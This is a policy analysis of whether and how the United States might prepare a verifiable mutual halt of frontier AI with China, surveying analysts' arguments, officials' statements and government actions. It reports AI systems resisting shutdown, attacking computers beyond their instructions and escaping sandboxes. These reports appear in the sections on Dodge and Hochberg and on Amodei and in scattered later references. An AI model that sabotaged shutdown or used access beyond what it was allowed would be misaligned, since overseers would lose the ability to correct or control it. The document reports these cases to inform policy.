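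Exercises could test whether officials would use a tested inspection system and a plan for restarting American AI. Half the groups would face a crisis with these tools and half without them. But each group makes only one recommendation, so Shenk and colleagues' 119 players would count as ten decisions. With about 30 groups, the exercises could detect only a very large effect, of about 50 percentage points.

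## Published arguments: security analysts and company leaders on a mutual halt

Without such an experiment, the closest substitute is published work by security-minded people outside government. These former officials, think-tank analysts and company leaders disagree mostly about what should come first. Some would start by talking to Beijing, some by cutting off its chips, and some by doing both while American companies slow down. Their arguments show which objections an offer of halt readiness has to answer, but not how many serving officials agree with them.

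### Pressure before agreement

Chris McGuire was the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia during Donald Trump's first term, and led policy on AI and China in Joe Biden's National Security Council. He is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire advised Trump to create the conditions for a later AI safety agreement rather than seek one at his summit with Xi Jinping in Beijing.

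McGuire argues that China is only eight months behind and thinks it can catch up, so it does not want to accept limits. At the two governments' only dialogue on AI safety, in 2024, the United States sent technical experts and China sent diplomats who complained about export controls. Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and they believe concessions to Washington weakened the Soviet Union. McGuire adds that any agreement made now would be "impossible to verify".

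He would therefore hold narrow talks about safety, keep export controls off the agenda, and tighten those controls as far as possible. Chinese companies can still buy some American chips, smuggle others, rent access to them through the cloud, or make their own with American tools. By his estimate, China will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American companies this year. Closing the loopholes could extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. Beijing would then be worried enough about American AI to want limits on it, and would keep to an agreement for fear that superior American models would expose any cheating.

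McGuire accepts that such a bargain would also constrain the United States, though only modestly. He therefore disagrees with advocates of a mutual halt more about timing and leverage than about reciprocity.

Timing is also a weakness of his plan. Even if Chinese progress stopped completely, the US lead would grow by at most one month per month. Extending it from eight months to 18 would take at least ten months, and extending it to 24 would take at least 16. If tighter controls only halved the speed of Chinese progress, those times would double to 20 and 32 months. The United States would have to keep racing in the meantime, so the plan better suits officials who think dangerous AI is years away than those who expect it within months.

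McGuire also relies on Beijing's fear of detection, although he thinks nobody can verify an agreement today. Better AI models might help analysts search satellite images and trade records, but they would not reveal what chips inside a closed building were doing. His bargain could not work until someone developed the monitoring equipment, and Scher and Thiergart expect most of the methods to need years of research. McGuire does not propose starting that research, but joint tests of monitoring devices would fit within the narrow safety talks he recommends.

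He thinks an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis could also change Beijing's mind, but that waiting for one would be reckless. He points out that Washington and Moscow had achieved nothing substantive before the 1962 crisis, and signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty only nine months after it. But by then their negotiators had been discussing test bans and how to monitor them for almost five years. If a crisis makes an AI agreement possible, governments will want to have done the technical work beforehand.

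### The case against any agreement

Some security analysts reject an agreement no matter how long the American lead is. Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026) that a treaty would bind only the United States, because the law would force American companies to comply while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, which published the paper, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded four semiconductor companies.

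They believe China wants AI arms control because it is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down, whereas McGuire believes China refuses arms control because it is behind and wants to catch up. Both could be right if Beijing favors unenforceable rules but opposes inspections. Washington could learn more by proposing a joint test of monitoring equipment, which would commit neither country to a halt. A refusal would support both accounts, while an acceptance would count against them, though not decisively, because China might take part mainly to learn about American AI.

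Dodge and Hochberg think verification is close to impossible because AI is a general-purpose technology. The same model can draft a legal document or a phishing campaign, and an inspector would see no difference in the equipment. This argument is strong against a treaty on how countries use AI but weaker against a halt, which restricts training, because inspectors can at least confirm that a data centre is switched off. Dodge and Hochberg also say that nobody can inspect or cap the hours that chips spend working, but Baker and colleagues have proposed ways to do so, even if those are not ready for use against a determined state.

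Their alternative is to deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and skilled people while developing AI as fast as possible. They admit enforcement is poor. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted chips through the cloud. To stop this, Washington would need to know where advanced chips are and who is using them, which is also part of being ready for a halt.

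Dodge and Hochberg take the danger of uncontrolled AI more seriously than their conclusion suggests. They cite an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a program meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs, and still did so in seven when researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. They infer that stopping such AI from spreading is extremely important. But export controls cannot stop an American company from losing control of its own model, and developing AI faster would leave less time to prevent that. Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote this part of their paper.

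### Talks as self-interest

Other analysts want Washington to explore slowing down with China now, without weakening China first. The Center for American Progress published *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) on 10 September, shortly before a planned dialogue between the two governments. In it, Adam Conner, Damian Murphy and Jonathan Fritz call for the two sides to agree on how to define urgent safety concerns and to share AI research. They hope this would help keep AI under human control while the two countries continue to compete.

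McGuire would object that Beijing uses such dialogues to seek technology that would help it catch up. How much that matters depends on what the two sides share. A method for telling whether a data centre is training a model would do little to help China's AI developers. Research that makes AI agents follow instructions more reliably could make Chinese models safer, but also more useful to the Chinese army.

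An official who doesn't value Chinese goodwill might still want talks for the information. Players in RAND's exercises wanted information most. Washington could learn something about China's programme from joint tests and inspections, but China would also learn about American AI, so the United States would benefit only if it gained more information than it gave away.

Leicht and Singer (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, another think tank, set out what a slowdown would require in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* Companies would first have to agree on what to slow. They could limit what models can do, how much computing power is used to develop new ones, or how they divide their resources between new and existing models. They would then need a way to check on each other, such as independent evaluators inside each company. Finally, the government would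 have to remove legal obstacles to cooperation, turn the companies' agreement into law so that no company could opt out, and extend it to other countries. Leicht noted that Trump was not interested and that Congress seemed unlikely to act in time.

The list gives a sceptical official a fair reason to hesitate, because the American companies that support pacing have not settled what China would be agreeing to. It is also a reason to fund work on verification. Scott Singer calls verification tools essential and the science behind them "nascent", and says it is not yet clear what is technically possible.

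Singer is more hopeful than McGuire about Beijing. In September, China rejected the idea of slowing down, but he thinks its position may change as Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. If he is right, China could become willing to negotiate even if it doesn't fall further behind and no disaster occurs. That would require Chinese companies to look for such signs and report them to their government.

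### Slowing down while denying China chips

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to slow American AI and hold China back at the same time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing because AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors since about the summer, and because in July a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computers that nobody had told them to attack. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over the entire internet.

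He had seen little sense in earlier calls for a pause, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He now thinks that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger. But he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

Amodei's plan has three steps. Each company would give independent evaluators the same sort of access its employees have, and Anthropic promised to do this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments. Democratic governments would also try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

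According to Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (2026), Amodei prefers "checkpoints" based on what models can do for the second step. For example, a model able to break out of the sealed environments in which companies test AI would need certified safety properties before release. Amodei thinks companies could get around limits on computing power more easily. But outsiders can measure computing power without examining a model, whereas shared checkpoints would require the United States and China to test each other's models. Checkpoints might therefore be harder for rival governments to accept, even if they work better among American companies.

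Amodei ranked four possible agreements with China, from the easiest to the hardest:

| Agreement with China | Amodei's assessment |
|---|---|
| A ban on using AI for biological weapons | Feasible |
| Testing before release through a global standards body | Hard to enforce |
| A speed limit on AI that improves itself | Just on the edge of possible |
| A full pause | Unlikely any time soon |

The model for the speed limit is SALT, the series of talks in which Washington and Moscow agreed to limit their nuclear missiles.

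Until China agrees to a deal, Amodei would let democracies slow down only by as much as they lead. An eight-month lead could give them at most eight extra months. If American companies worked at half speed and Chinese companies at full speed, the lead would be gone in 16 months, and the American companies would have done eight months of work in that time. Eight extra months is less than the year or two he wants for safety research, but a lead of 18 to 24 months would cover most or all of it.

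This helps explain why chip controls are part of his safety plan. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling. China's commerce ministry called the essay evidence that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony. Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers, so it would benefit from chip controls whether or not they made a halt more likely.

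In November, Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build it first, and proposed an American law that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises Amodei's answer to the objection that China would catch up: America has other ways to restrain China, has to weigh that worry against safety, and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz agrees with all three points.

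Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller experiments and its competitors' work continue. If the estimate is right, security officials have almost nothing to fear from one company's delay, but the delay also adds almost no time for safety research.

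On 6 December, Amodei was more open to a full pause. He wrote that American companies should pause only as part of a global move that included China, and that the chance of China joining was "very low", "but we should try" (AsiaOne, *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does*, 2026). *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that the freeze would also have to be verifiable. This is close to what Anthropic said in June. Amodei thought it more realistic that democracies would slow down while constraining China with export controls, and that China would limit its own AI because the technology threatens the Communist Party. That outcome would need no treaty, but neither country could be sure that the other would keep holding back.

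### Would a longer lead make a mutual halt easier?

McGuire and Amodei both want the United States to get further ahead of China before or while it seeks limits. A longer lead would make cheating less dangerous. If the United States took eight months to detect a breach and resume work, it could lose all of an eight-month lead but would keep at least ten months of an 18-month lead. With the longer lead, Washington could accept slower or less intrusive inspections, which Beijing might also find easier to accept.

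The effect on China's willingness to join is harder to predict. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue by the blogger Scott Alexander, a supporter of a mutual pause says that China has more reason to stop than America does because it is losing the race. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, however, the danger must be greater to make a country pause when it is far behind than when the two sides are level.

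The disagreement is about what China expects from a halt. As an illustration, China could start with the same payoffs as the United States in the earlier worked example, including 2.5 for racing alone and 0 for halting alone. A longer American lead makes a mutual race worse for China, but it may also make a mutual halt worse.

| What China expects | Payoff for a mutual halt | Payoff for a mutual race | Halting pays if the chance that America halts exceeds |
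|---|---|---|---|
| A close race | 3 | 2 | 80% |
| Defeat in a race | 3 | 1 | 67% |
| Defeat in a race, and some loss from staying behind in a halt | 2.6 | 1 | 91% |
| Defeat in a race, and a larger loss from staying behind in a halt | 2.4 | 1 | Never |

McGuire's argument matches the second row, where fear of losing makes China readier to stop. In the last two rows, a small change in the terms of the halt can undo that effect. China may prefer to gamble on catching up if a halt would freeze it in second place.

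Washington could make a halt more attractive to China by offering something in return. China's main complaint is about export controls, but McGuire would exclude them from the talks and Amodei would keep them in place. That leaves limits on American AI as the main thing to offer. Those limits might matter a lot to a government that feared American AI, if it believed Washington would observe them.

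China could also respond to a growing American lead with force. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) warns that an overwhelming lead could look to Beijing like "a closing window". He cites FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which suggested in a 2025 report that if China thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American projects. Katzke and Futerman make a similar argument about a race to superintelligence.

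McGuire is counting on the same fear to get China to negotiate. China is more likely to negotiate than attack if it can see an agreement that would protect it, and tested ways of verifying that both countries have halted would make such an agreement more believable. An official who favours maximum pressure therefore has a reason to want halt readiness in place before the pressure starts to work.

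A very long lead might instead persuade Washington that it does not need China's cooperation. *America First*, an online essay, describes the United States as the only country able to produce a frontier model and asks whether it could control the pace of AI development on its own. The essay argues that coordination matters only if China might otherwise overtake. Acting alone would spare officials the need to trust Beijing, but it would be a unilateral slowdown and could last only as long as the lead. Officials who had worked to gain a two-year lead might also prefer to keep it.

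### Why a mutual halt sounds unilateral

In Alexander's dialogue, the supporter proposes that America negotiate a pause that both countries could monitor and enforce. The opponent replies that America cannot pause unilaterally because China would destroy it. The supporter asks whether the real worry is that China would refuse or cheat, or that people would lose the benefits of AI. Each time, the opponent repeats that China will race ahead while America pauses.

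At one point the supporter describes something close to mutual standby capacity. The two countries would build the means to pause and agree on a "red line" that would trigger a pause and "green lines" that would let development resume. Existing AI services would keep running. The opponent again objects to a unilateral pause.

In a satirical dialogue, Alexander says that almost nobody wants a unilateral pause. He quotes the campaign group Pause AI, which asks for a treaty that China would also have to sign, and MIRI founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes that the goal is not for one country to stop alone and fall behind. Because the dialogue is satire, it is better evidence of what supporters propose than of what their opponents think. Alexander does not mention that MIRI's *Summary* allows for a short American pause in some circumstances.

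Some opponents understand that the proposed halt is mutual but are sure that China would cheat, so they believe that only the United States would actually stop. The Joint Chiefs said much the same in 1960 about a testing moratorium that they could not verify, and Dodge and Hochberg say it about AI. To answer this objection, advocates have to show that the United States would detect a breach and could restart in time, rather than repeat that the halt would be mutual.

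The order of events adds to the confusion. Alexander quotes David Krueger, a pause advocate, who proposes a conditional pause agreed first by company leaders, then by the United States and China, and then by the rest of the world. Leicht also starts with an agreement among companies and ends with other countries. Conditional promises need not slow anyone down until others join. But Anthropic has already delayed a training run, while Chinese restraint is still only hoped for, so an official who looks at events so far will see only Americans slowing down.

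Headlines can omit a plan's conditions entirely. The headline of Leavy (2026), *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, describes Amodei's plan, under which American companies would slow by no more than their lead and China would get no advanced chips. The plan does let American companies give up some of that lead before China agrees to anything, so the headline exaggerates a real drawback. An offer that only builds readiness for a halt would avoid that drawback.

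### Whether to name China or AI as the threat

Amodei warns about both Chinese dominance and uncontrolled AI, and the two warnings lead an official towards different views of the race. The first emphasises the advantage of coming first, which in the model by Abraham and colleagues makes the race more like a prisoner's dilemma, while the second emphasises the shared danger, which makes it more like an assurance game.

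Bauschard thinks Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI could escape human control while assuming that it would obey the Chinese government. But Amodei's argument allows for both outcomes. He writes that Chinese projects would risk losing control of AI and that, even if they kept control, they could use AI-driven drones to dominate democracies. He is less convincing when he adds that American companies are "carefully preventing" a loss of control, since the same essay describes OpenAI's agents attacking other computers and mentions milder incidents at Anthropic.

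Bauschard also asks what a Chinese lead would consist of. China might have better robots and America better military software, and a high score on a test does not mean a country can build drones. An official could answer that a decisive advantage in hacking would be enough, but that would justify keeping a lead in hacking and defences against it more clearly than racing on every kind of AI.

Naming China as the threat may also make China less willing to cooperate. In a letter to Singapore's Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser argues that Beijing will not negotiate with people who call it a "grave danger". The adviser cites a study which found that negative descriptions of an adversary make the public more opposed to working with it against a common threat, but concedes that the study did not test political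 leaders.

Amodei's language might reassure American officials even if it puts Beijing off. Mattes and Weeks found that Americans were more forgiving of a conciliatory gesture when a hawk made it. Their experiment was about presidents, but a company leader who wants to deny China chips may also find it easier to persuade officials that a mutual halt is not a favour to Beijing.

Amodei's December post suggests a way to name AI as the threat without asking either government to trust the other. He expects China to limit its own AI because AI endangers the Communist Party's hold on power. American officials who doubt that Beijing cares about humanity may more easily believe that the party wants to survive. But the party might restrict what Chinese citizens can use while continuing to build more powerful models for the state, so Washington would still need to check what the restrictions covered.

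## Official statements: what US leaders have said about slowing AI

Through much of 2026, American leaders said publicly that the United States must stay ahead of China in AI and not slow down. Most were responding to calls for American companies to slow down, or attacking domestic regulation. Hardly any were responding to a proposal that would also bind China, so their statements are better evidence of their views on a unilateral pause than of their views on readiness for a mutual halt.

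### From the Beijing summit to the July letter

On 14 May, while President Trump was in China for a summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up some kind of AI safety protocol. He said this was possible only because the United States was ahead, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). He was not describing a halt.

Like McGuire, Bessent wanted to negotiate from strength. McGuire thinks an eight-month lead is too short to make Beijing accept limits, but Bessent thought the existing lead was enough to start talking. An official who shared Bessent's view would have a reason to begin work on mutual standby capacity while the lead lasted, but would resist anything that used up the lead before there was an agreement.

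Lawmakers were more wary that week. Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, argued against letting China have Nvidia's most advanced chips. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, wrote to the administration that AI was a "particularly difficult domain" because Washington had to win the race while managing serious security problems.

A third message from Congress came closer to halt readiness, though its purpose was to defend computer systems. Thirty-two House members from both parties wrote to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, about AI models that find software flaws faster than anyone can fix them. They wrote that federal agencies had to be able to recognise important new capabilities and respond quickly, however fast AI advanced. A government would need that same ability to know when a trigger for a halt had occurred. The lawmakers also asked for more defenders to get access to the models.

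Anthropic's report, published on 4 June, asked for the option to slow or pause AI development. The Straits Times overstated this in its headline, *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026). Four days after the report, David Sacks told Fox Business that America was only six to nine months ahead of China and that overregulation could cost it the lead (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, still co-chairs a White House council on science and technology. His warning was about American rules, which would restrain China no more than a unilateral pause would, and it may not have been a reply to Anthropic.

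Trump's clearest instruction to security officials also became public on 8 June. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that he told national security agencies in a memorandum to move faster on AI and work more closely with AI companies. This conflicts with a halt less than it seems to, because agencies can adopt existing models quickly while nobody trains new ones. Trump also told the agencies to protect frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries, which Barnett and Scher would count as useful preparation for a halt.

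In late July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the House science committee that American technological dominance "cannot be taken for granted". The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, warned that the Chinese Communist Party had made AI a national priority. *US pushes AI science race against China* (2026) describes a hearing about research funding and reform, where nobody was responding to a proposed slowdown.

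The employees' letter appeared a few days later, on 28 July. The Next Web reported that Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, linked it to a proposed bill for an AI "kill switch". A switch that only Washington controlled would be one domestic tool for a halt. The administration's known position was less favourable, as it had argued that international governance of AI would put the United States at a disadvantage against China. The Next Web suggested that this position might be softening because frontier models had begun to find and exploit real security holes.

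### "Whoever wins with AI wins"

As he left Dallas on 10 September, Trump dismissed fears that AI could cause human extinction, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). Amodei published his essay on pacing two days later, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him. On 13 September a reporter at Trump's golf resort in Ireland asked him whether the industry should slow down or accept regulation.

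Trump said that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way. "Whoever wins with AI wins," he said. He accepted that "we can put guardrails", but blamed unnamed "negative forces" for warning of dangers that he said would never happen. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) also reports that he thought winning would help to deal with the risks.

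The question was about American industry, and neither the reporter nor Trump mentioned a slowdown that China would join. Amodei had proposed agreements with authoritarian governments, but only as the last of his three steps. Trump therefore rejected something close to a unilateral pause.

His reasons still give some idea of how he might see a mutual halt. If whoever wins AI wins everything, coming first is enormously valuable, and if the dangers are imaginary, racing adds no risk. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, those two beliefs produce a prisoner's dilemma, so a promise of Chinese restraint would not change the mind of someone who held both firmly. But Trump also said he wanted to keep the lead, and a mutual halt that China observed could preserve it. His remarks were only a few sentences at a golf tournament, so they are weak evidence of whether he cares more about winning the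 race or keeping the lead.

The next day, Trump called the warnings "a hoax" in a phone call to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference. Trump wrote on social media that the only safeguard America needed was a strong and smart president. According to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026), he also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

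### Sacks and the antitrust waiver

Amodei had asked for an antitrust waiver so that AI companies could coordinate on safety, because antitrust law limits what competitors may agree among themselves. Sacks told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", saying that they already set the pace and could slow down whenever they liked.

He also questioned their motives, saying the proposal smacked of "regulatory capture", in which established companies shape the rules to hold back newer rivals. He pointed out that the companies had a selfish reason for caution, because they could face huge liability claims if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. He preferred the threat of lawsuits to a system of government approval, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

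Sacks told Bloomberg in an interview on 14 September that making a safe product was a basic duty, and that companies should not ask for an antitrust or liability waiver in exchange. He said it felt as if they were bargaining with the government. According to a Chinese account of the interview, 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), he also called standards for transparency and auditing a good idea, provided that the auditors were truly independent of the AI companies.

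This position is hard to reconcile with what he said in June. A month of delay shrinks America's lead by the same amount whether companies choose it or the government orders it. If one company slowed alone, the country would lose little of its lead because the company's American rivals would carry on, but for the same reason safety would improve little. *Pacing the Frontier* had noted in July that each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally, and telling each company to decide for itself leaves that pressure in place.

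Sacks's advice also could not lead to a halt that included China. OpenAI and Anthropic cannot negotiate inspections with Beijing or order an American rival to stop. In September, he objected mainly to a larger role for government, which a mutual halt would require.

### Congress

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, was more worried about the technology than Trump was. On 13 September he called for "some guardrails, some safety measures" so that AI "doesn't run away", and said organising a meeting with industry leaders was a top priority. But he did not want America to lose its edge over China, which he called a national security threat. Later that month he said there was no need to pause AI or regulate it heavily, because the country could then fall behind. The South Korean news report *트럼프, AI 수장들과 회동⋯'속도조절론' 머리 맞댄다* (정, 2026) notes that he accepted a need for transparency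 and oversight.

Johnson accepted that AI could run out of control but opposed a pause because China would gain from it. Of the reasons leaders gave that month, this was the one that halt readiness addresses most directly. His response to a reciprocal offer would therefore be better evidence than Trump's of whether such an offer persuades security-minded Republicans. Johnson had not said that he would support a pause if China joined one.

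Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, wanted "decisive action now so that we can slow down" the pace of development. In the remarks that Superville and Tang quote, he did not make this depend on China. He therefore went further than the July letter, which included no call to slow down yet. A hawk could cite his remarks as evidence for the most damaging objection to halt readiness, that once the US government has the tools to stop AI, politicians will use them without waiting for China.

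Jeffries does not speak for every Democrat with a say in security policy. Coons wanted to deny China chips, but a lawmaker could hold that view and also support a slowdown, as Amodei does. Neither Jeffries nor Johnson set out concrete steps, and Congress had repeatedly failed to pass narrower AI regulation.

### Trump, Xi and the AI executives in late September

Trump hardened his position on international rules around the time of Chinese President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September. He wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", a position that Gold contrasted even with Xi's (*White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, 2026). He also said the United States "rejects" any global attempt to regulate AI (ABC News, *Top AI leaders to meet with Trump at White House*, 2026).

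On 27 September Trump had a late private dinner with Amodei. Armstrong Williams, a commentator quoted in *White House to convene Trump, Johnson and AI leaders Tuesday* (2026), took it as a sign that the president was listening to more views than before. But Trump did not change his public position. Two days later he promised to "never stifle" AI and said that America was "leading by a lot" (Kinnard, *'We can't stifle it'*, 2026).

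Trump's claim that the lead is large could also support the case for slowing down. Amodei would let democracies slow down by no more than their lead, so a longer lead allows a longer slowdown. On Sacks's June estimate, American companies could spend at most six to nine extra months on safety before China caught up. They could spend more if Trump is right.

Trump made the promise on the day he had lunch at the White House with Amodei, Musk, Huang, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other executives. Bessent, Johnson and Vice President JD Vance also attended. Afterwards Trump announced a voluntary accord and praised the companies' "self-policing". According to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Vance also preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

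The companies agreed to have outside auditors check that their AI systems work as intended, and to strengthen internal controls so that AI does not break into other systems (정, 2026, *트럼프, AI 기업 수장과 오찬...'백악관 SI 협약' 서명*). Trump called the accord a kind of safeguard. These promises bind only American companies and do not require them to slow down, so Trump could accept them without conceding anything in the race.

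### Has anyone answered the request for tools?

By the end of September, none of the officials quoted here had directly accepted or refused the July letter's request for an international effort to develop pacing tools, but three had made relevant statements.

On 20 September, Kratsios told Fox News that companies worried about their own technology should simply stop, and that nobody needed to force them. He added that the government already had enough tools for such problems and had used them before, according to 凤凰网's *白宫反问AI公司* (2026), which relays a Business Insider account. He may have meant June, when the administration used export control law to block two Anthropic models for a couple of weeks.

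Washington can use powers like that to stop an American company, but not to find out what is happening inside a Chinese data centre, which was the purpose of the international part of the request. Kratsios was also replying to executives who wanted to pause, not to the employees' letter. In the same interview, he said that talks with China were essential and could be productive on avoiding shared risks. An official who believes that could support a joint test of monitoring equipment without changing his mind about a pause.

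Trump's rejection of global regulation does not cover a joint US–China test of cable taps or chip counts, because such a test would not regulate anyone. His officials could still turn it down because they see it as a first step towards regulation.

Lieu was the most favourable, although his bill would address only the American side of the problem. A domestic kill switch with no way to check on China would worry security officials more than the July letter did, because it could enforce a halt only in the United States.

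The accord might help indirectly. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the July letter and wrote that he would like AI labs to start designing coordination mechanisms before the government got involved. Outside auditors who already work inside American companies could later confirm that those companies had slowed down. But China would have to trust those auditors, and the US government would need auditors it trusted in China.

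### Which objections would a reciprocal halt answer?

These leaders gave several reasons for rejecting a slowdown, and often more than one at a time.

| Objection | Who raised it | Would it help if China had to stop too? |
|---|---|---|
| America would lose its lead | Trump, Johnson, Sacks | Yes, if the United States could detect a breach and restart quickly |
| China cannot be trusted | Babin and Coons, in part | Only with verification |
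| Government should not regulate AI | Trump, Vance, Sacks | No |
| The danger is exaggerated | Trump, Sacks | No |
| AI companies have selfish motives | Trump, Sacks | No |

The most common objection was that the US would lose its lead. Requiring China to halt too was meant to answer this objection, but a written condition is not enough, because the US could still lose its lead if it responded slowly to a breach.

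Distrust of China was less prominent in these statements than in the published arguments. Babin described Beijing's ambitions and Coons wanted to withhold chips, but none of these leaders said that China would cheat on an agreement to stop, and Kratsios expected useful talks. One explanation is that nobody had presented them with an agreement. Dodge and Hochberg say that the Chinese Communist Party would let its companies ignore a treaty, and officials would probably raise the same objection once Washington considered an actual draft.

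Requiring China to halt too could strengthen the dislike of regulation. To prove to Beijing that American companies had stopped, Washington would need legal power over their training runs and the right to bring inspectors into their data centres. That is far more government intervention than the audits Sacks was willing to accept. An official who opposes federal rules on principle might object less to a voluntary American slowdown than to a verified halt shared with China.

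Sacks told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), that the fears about AI were "becoming a panic". The trigger for a halt could reassure a sceptic like him more than the reciprocal condition, because the trigger will never occur if he is right. He may still see no reason to pay for preparing. Trump is not a complete sceptic either. On 19 September, five days after he called the warnings a hoax, he announced an "AI Force" to coordinate the response to AI that escapes control.

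Suspicion of the companies is about who is making the proposal, so China's participation would not make Anthropic look less self-interested to someone who thinks it wants to shut out competitors. The experiments by Mattes and Weeks suggest that a hawk with no stake in the industry, such as a retired general, would be more persuasive. Advocates could also request tools separately from an antitrust waiver. Sacks objected to the waiver as a bargaining demand, and a government programme to develop monitoring equipment would not need one.

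### What public statements leave out

Apart from Trump, none of these speakers commands armed forces or runs an intelligence agency, and none spoke for the House Select Committee on China. Most are politicians or advisers on technology and the economy. Trump and Sacks said the most, but a general who tracks Chinese AI may judge the danger quite differently. The Five Eyes agencies, which study threats, warned in June that AI able to cripple governments was months away, which is hard to reconcile with calling the danger a hoax.

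People who work for the president also have reason to keep quiet when they disagree with him. After Trump told security agencies to speed up and promised never to stifle AI, an official who favoured preparing for a halt would have risked his job by saying so publicly. The same pressure could hide opposition under a president who wanted an agreement. In 1963, for example, Kennedy tried to keep the Joint Chiefs' objections to the test ban quiet.

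Reports from inside the administration show more disagreement than the speeches do. While officials were drafting an executive order on AI, Bessent and Cairncross clashed over who was responsible for what. Bessent feared that Cairncross was moving too slowly to protect infrastructure and the financial system from the risks of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to E&E News, which cited two senior officials and two other people who spoke anonymously. In public, Bessent had talked about America's lead. The dispute shows that a senior official took the danger seriously, but it was about the speed of the government's response and does not show that either man wanted AI to slow down.

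*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in August the White House was working with AI companies on safety measures it did not disclose, while lawmakers criticised its strategy as "ad-hoc". These measures could include ways to stop a dangerous model. If so, the administration may have been building part of the readiness for a halt while its leaders campaigned against slowing down.

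Trump also had a diplomatic reason to sound uninterested. When he spoke in Ireland, Xi was due at the White House later that month, and a president who expects to bargain over AI gains nothing by telling his rival beforehand that he wants a deal. Trump may also have been sincerely uninterested.

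## Government actions: what Washington has agreed to, ordered and funded

While American leaders publicly refused to slow AI down, their government opened talks with China about the dangers of AI, agreed to exchange warnings of serious accidents, and briefly blocked two models made by an American company. None of the agreements the two countries had announced by early December 2026 covered a halt or how to verify one.

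Washington could approach a mutual halt in six steps, each of which would bind it more tightly than the one before.

| Step | What Washington would commit to | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | Meeting and exchanging views | Agreed in September |
| Incident warnings | Telling China about serious accidents | Agreed in September, without public rules |
| Shared testing methods | Explaining how it evaluates models | Expected, according to Bessent |
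| Verification research | Developing ways to check a halt | Not among the announced topics |
| Standby commitment | Keeping the means to stop, for use if China stops too | None announced |
| Halt | Stopping frontier AI development | None announced |

The first three steps would make a continuing race less dangerous. Verification research is the first step that would help either country check whether the other had stopped.

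### The talks from May to September

At the Beijing summit in May, American and Chinese officials discussed a protocol to keep criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). This was an easy place to start, because neither country falls behind in the race by keeping such groups away from its models. The officials also discussed a regular dialogue on AI but did not set one up.

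Relations over AI then got worse. On 8 September the National Security Agency and two other US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models, and said the Chinese government probably knew. China called the accusation groundless. Twelve days later Bessent met He Lifeng, China's vice-premier for economic policy, in New York. Bessent told reporters that the dialogue now existed, and that he had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. He did not explain how the system would work (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

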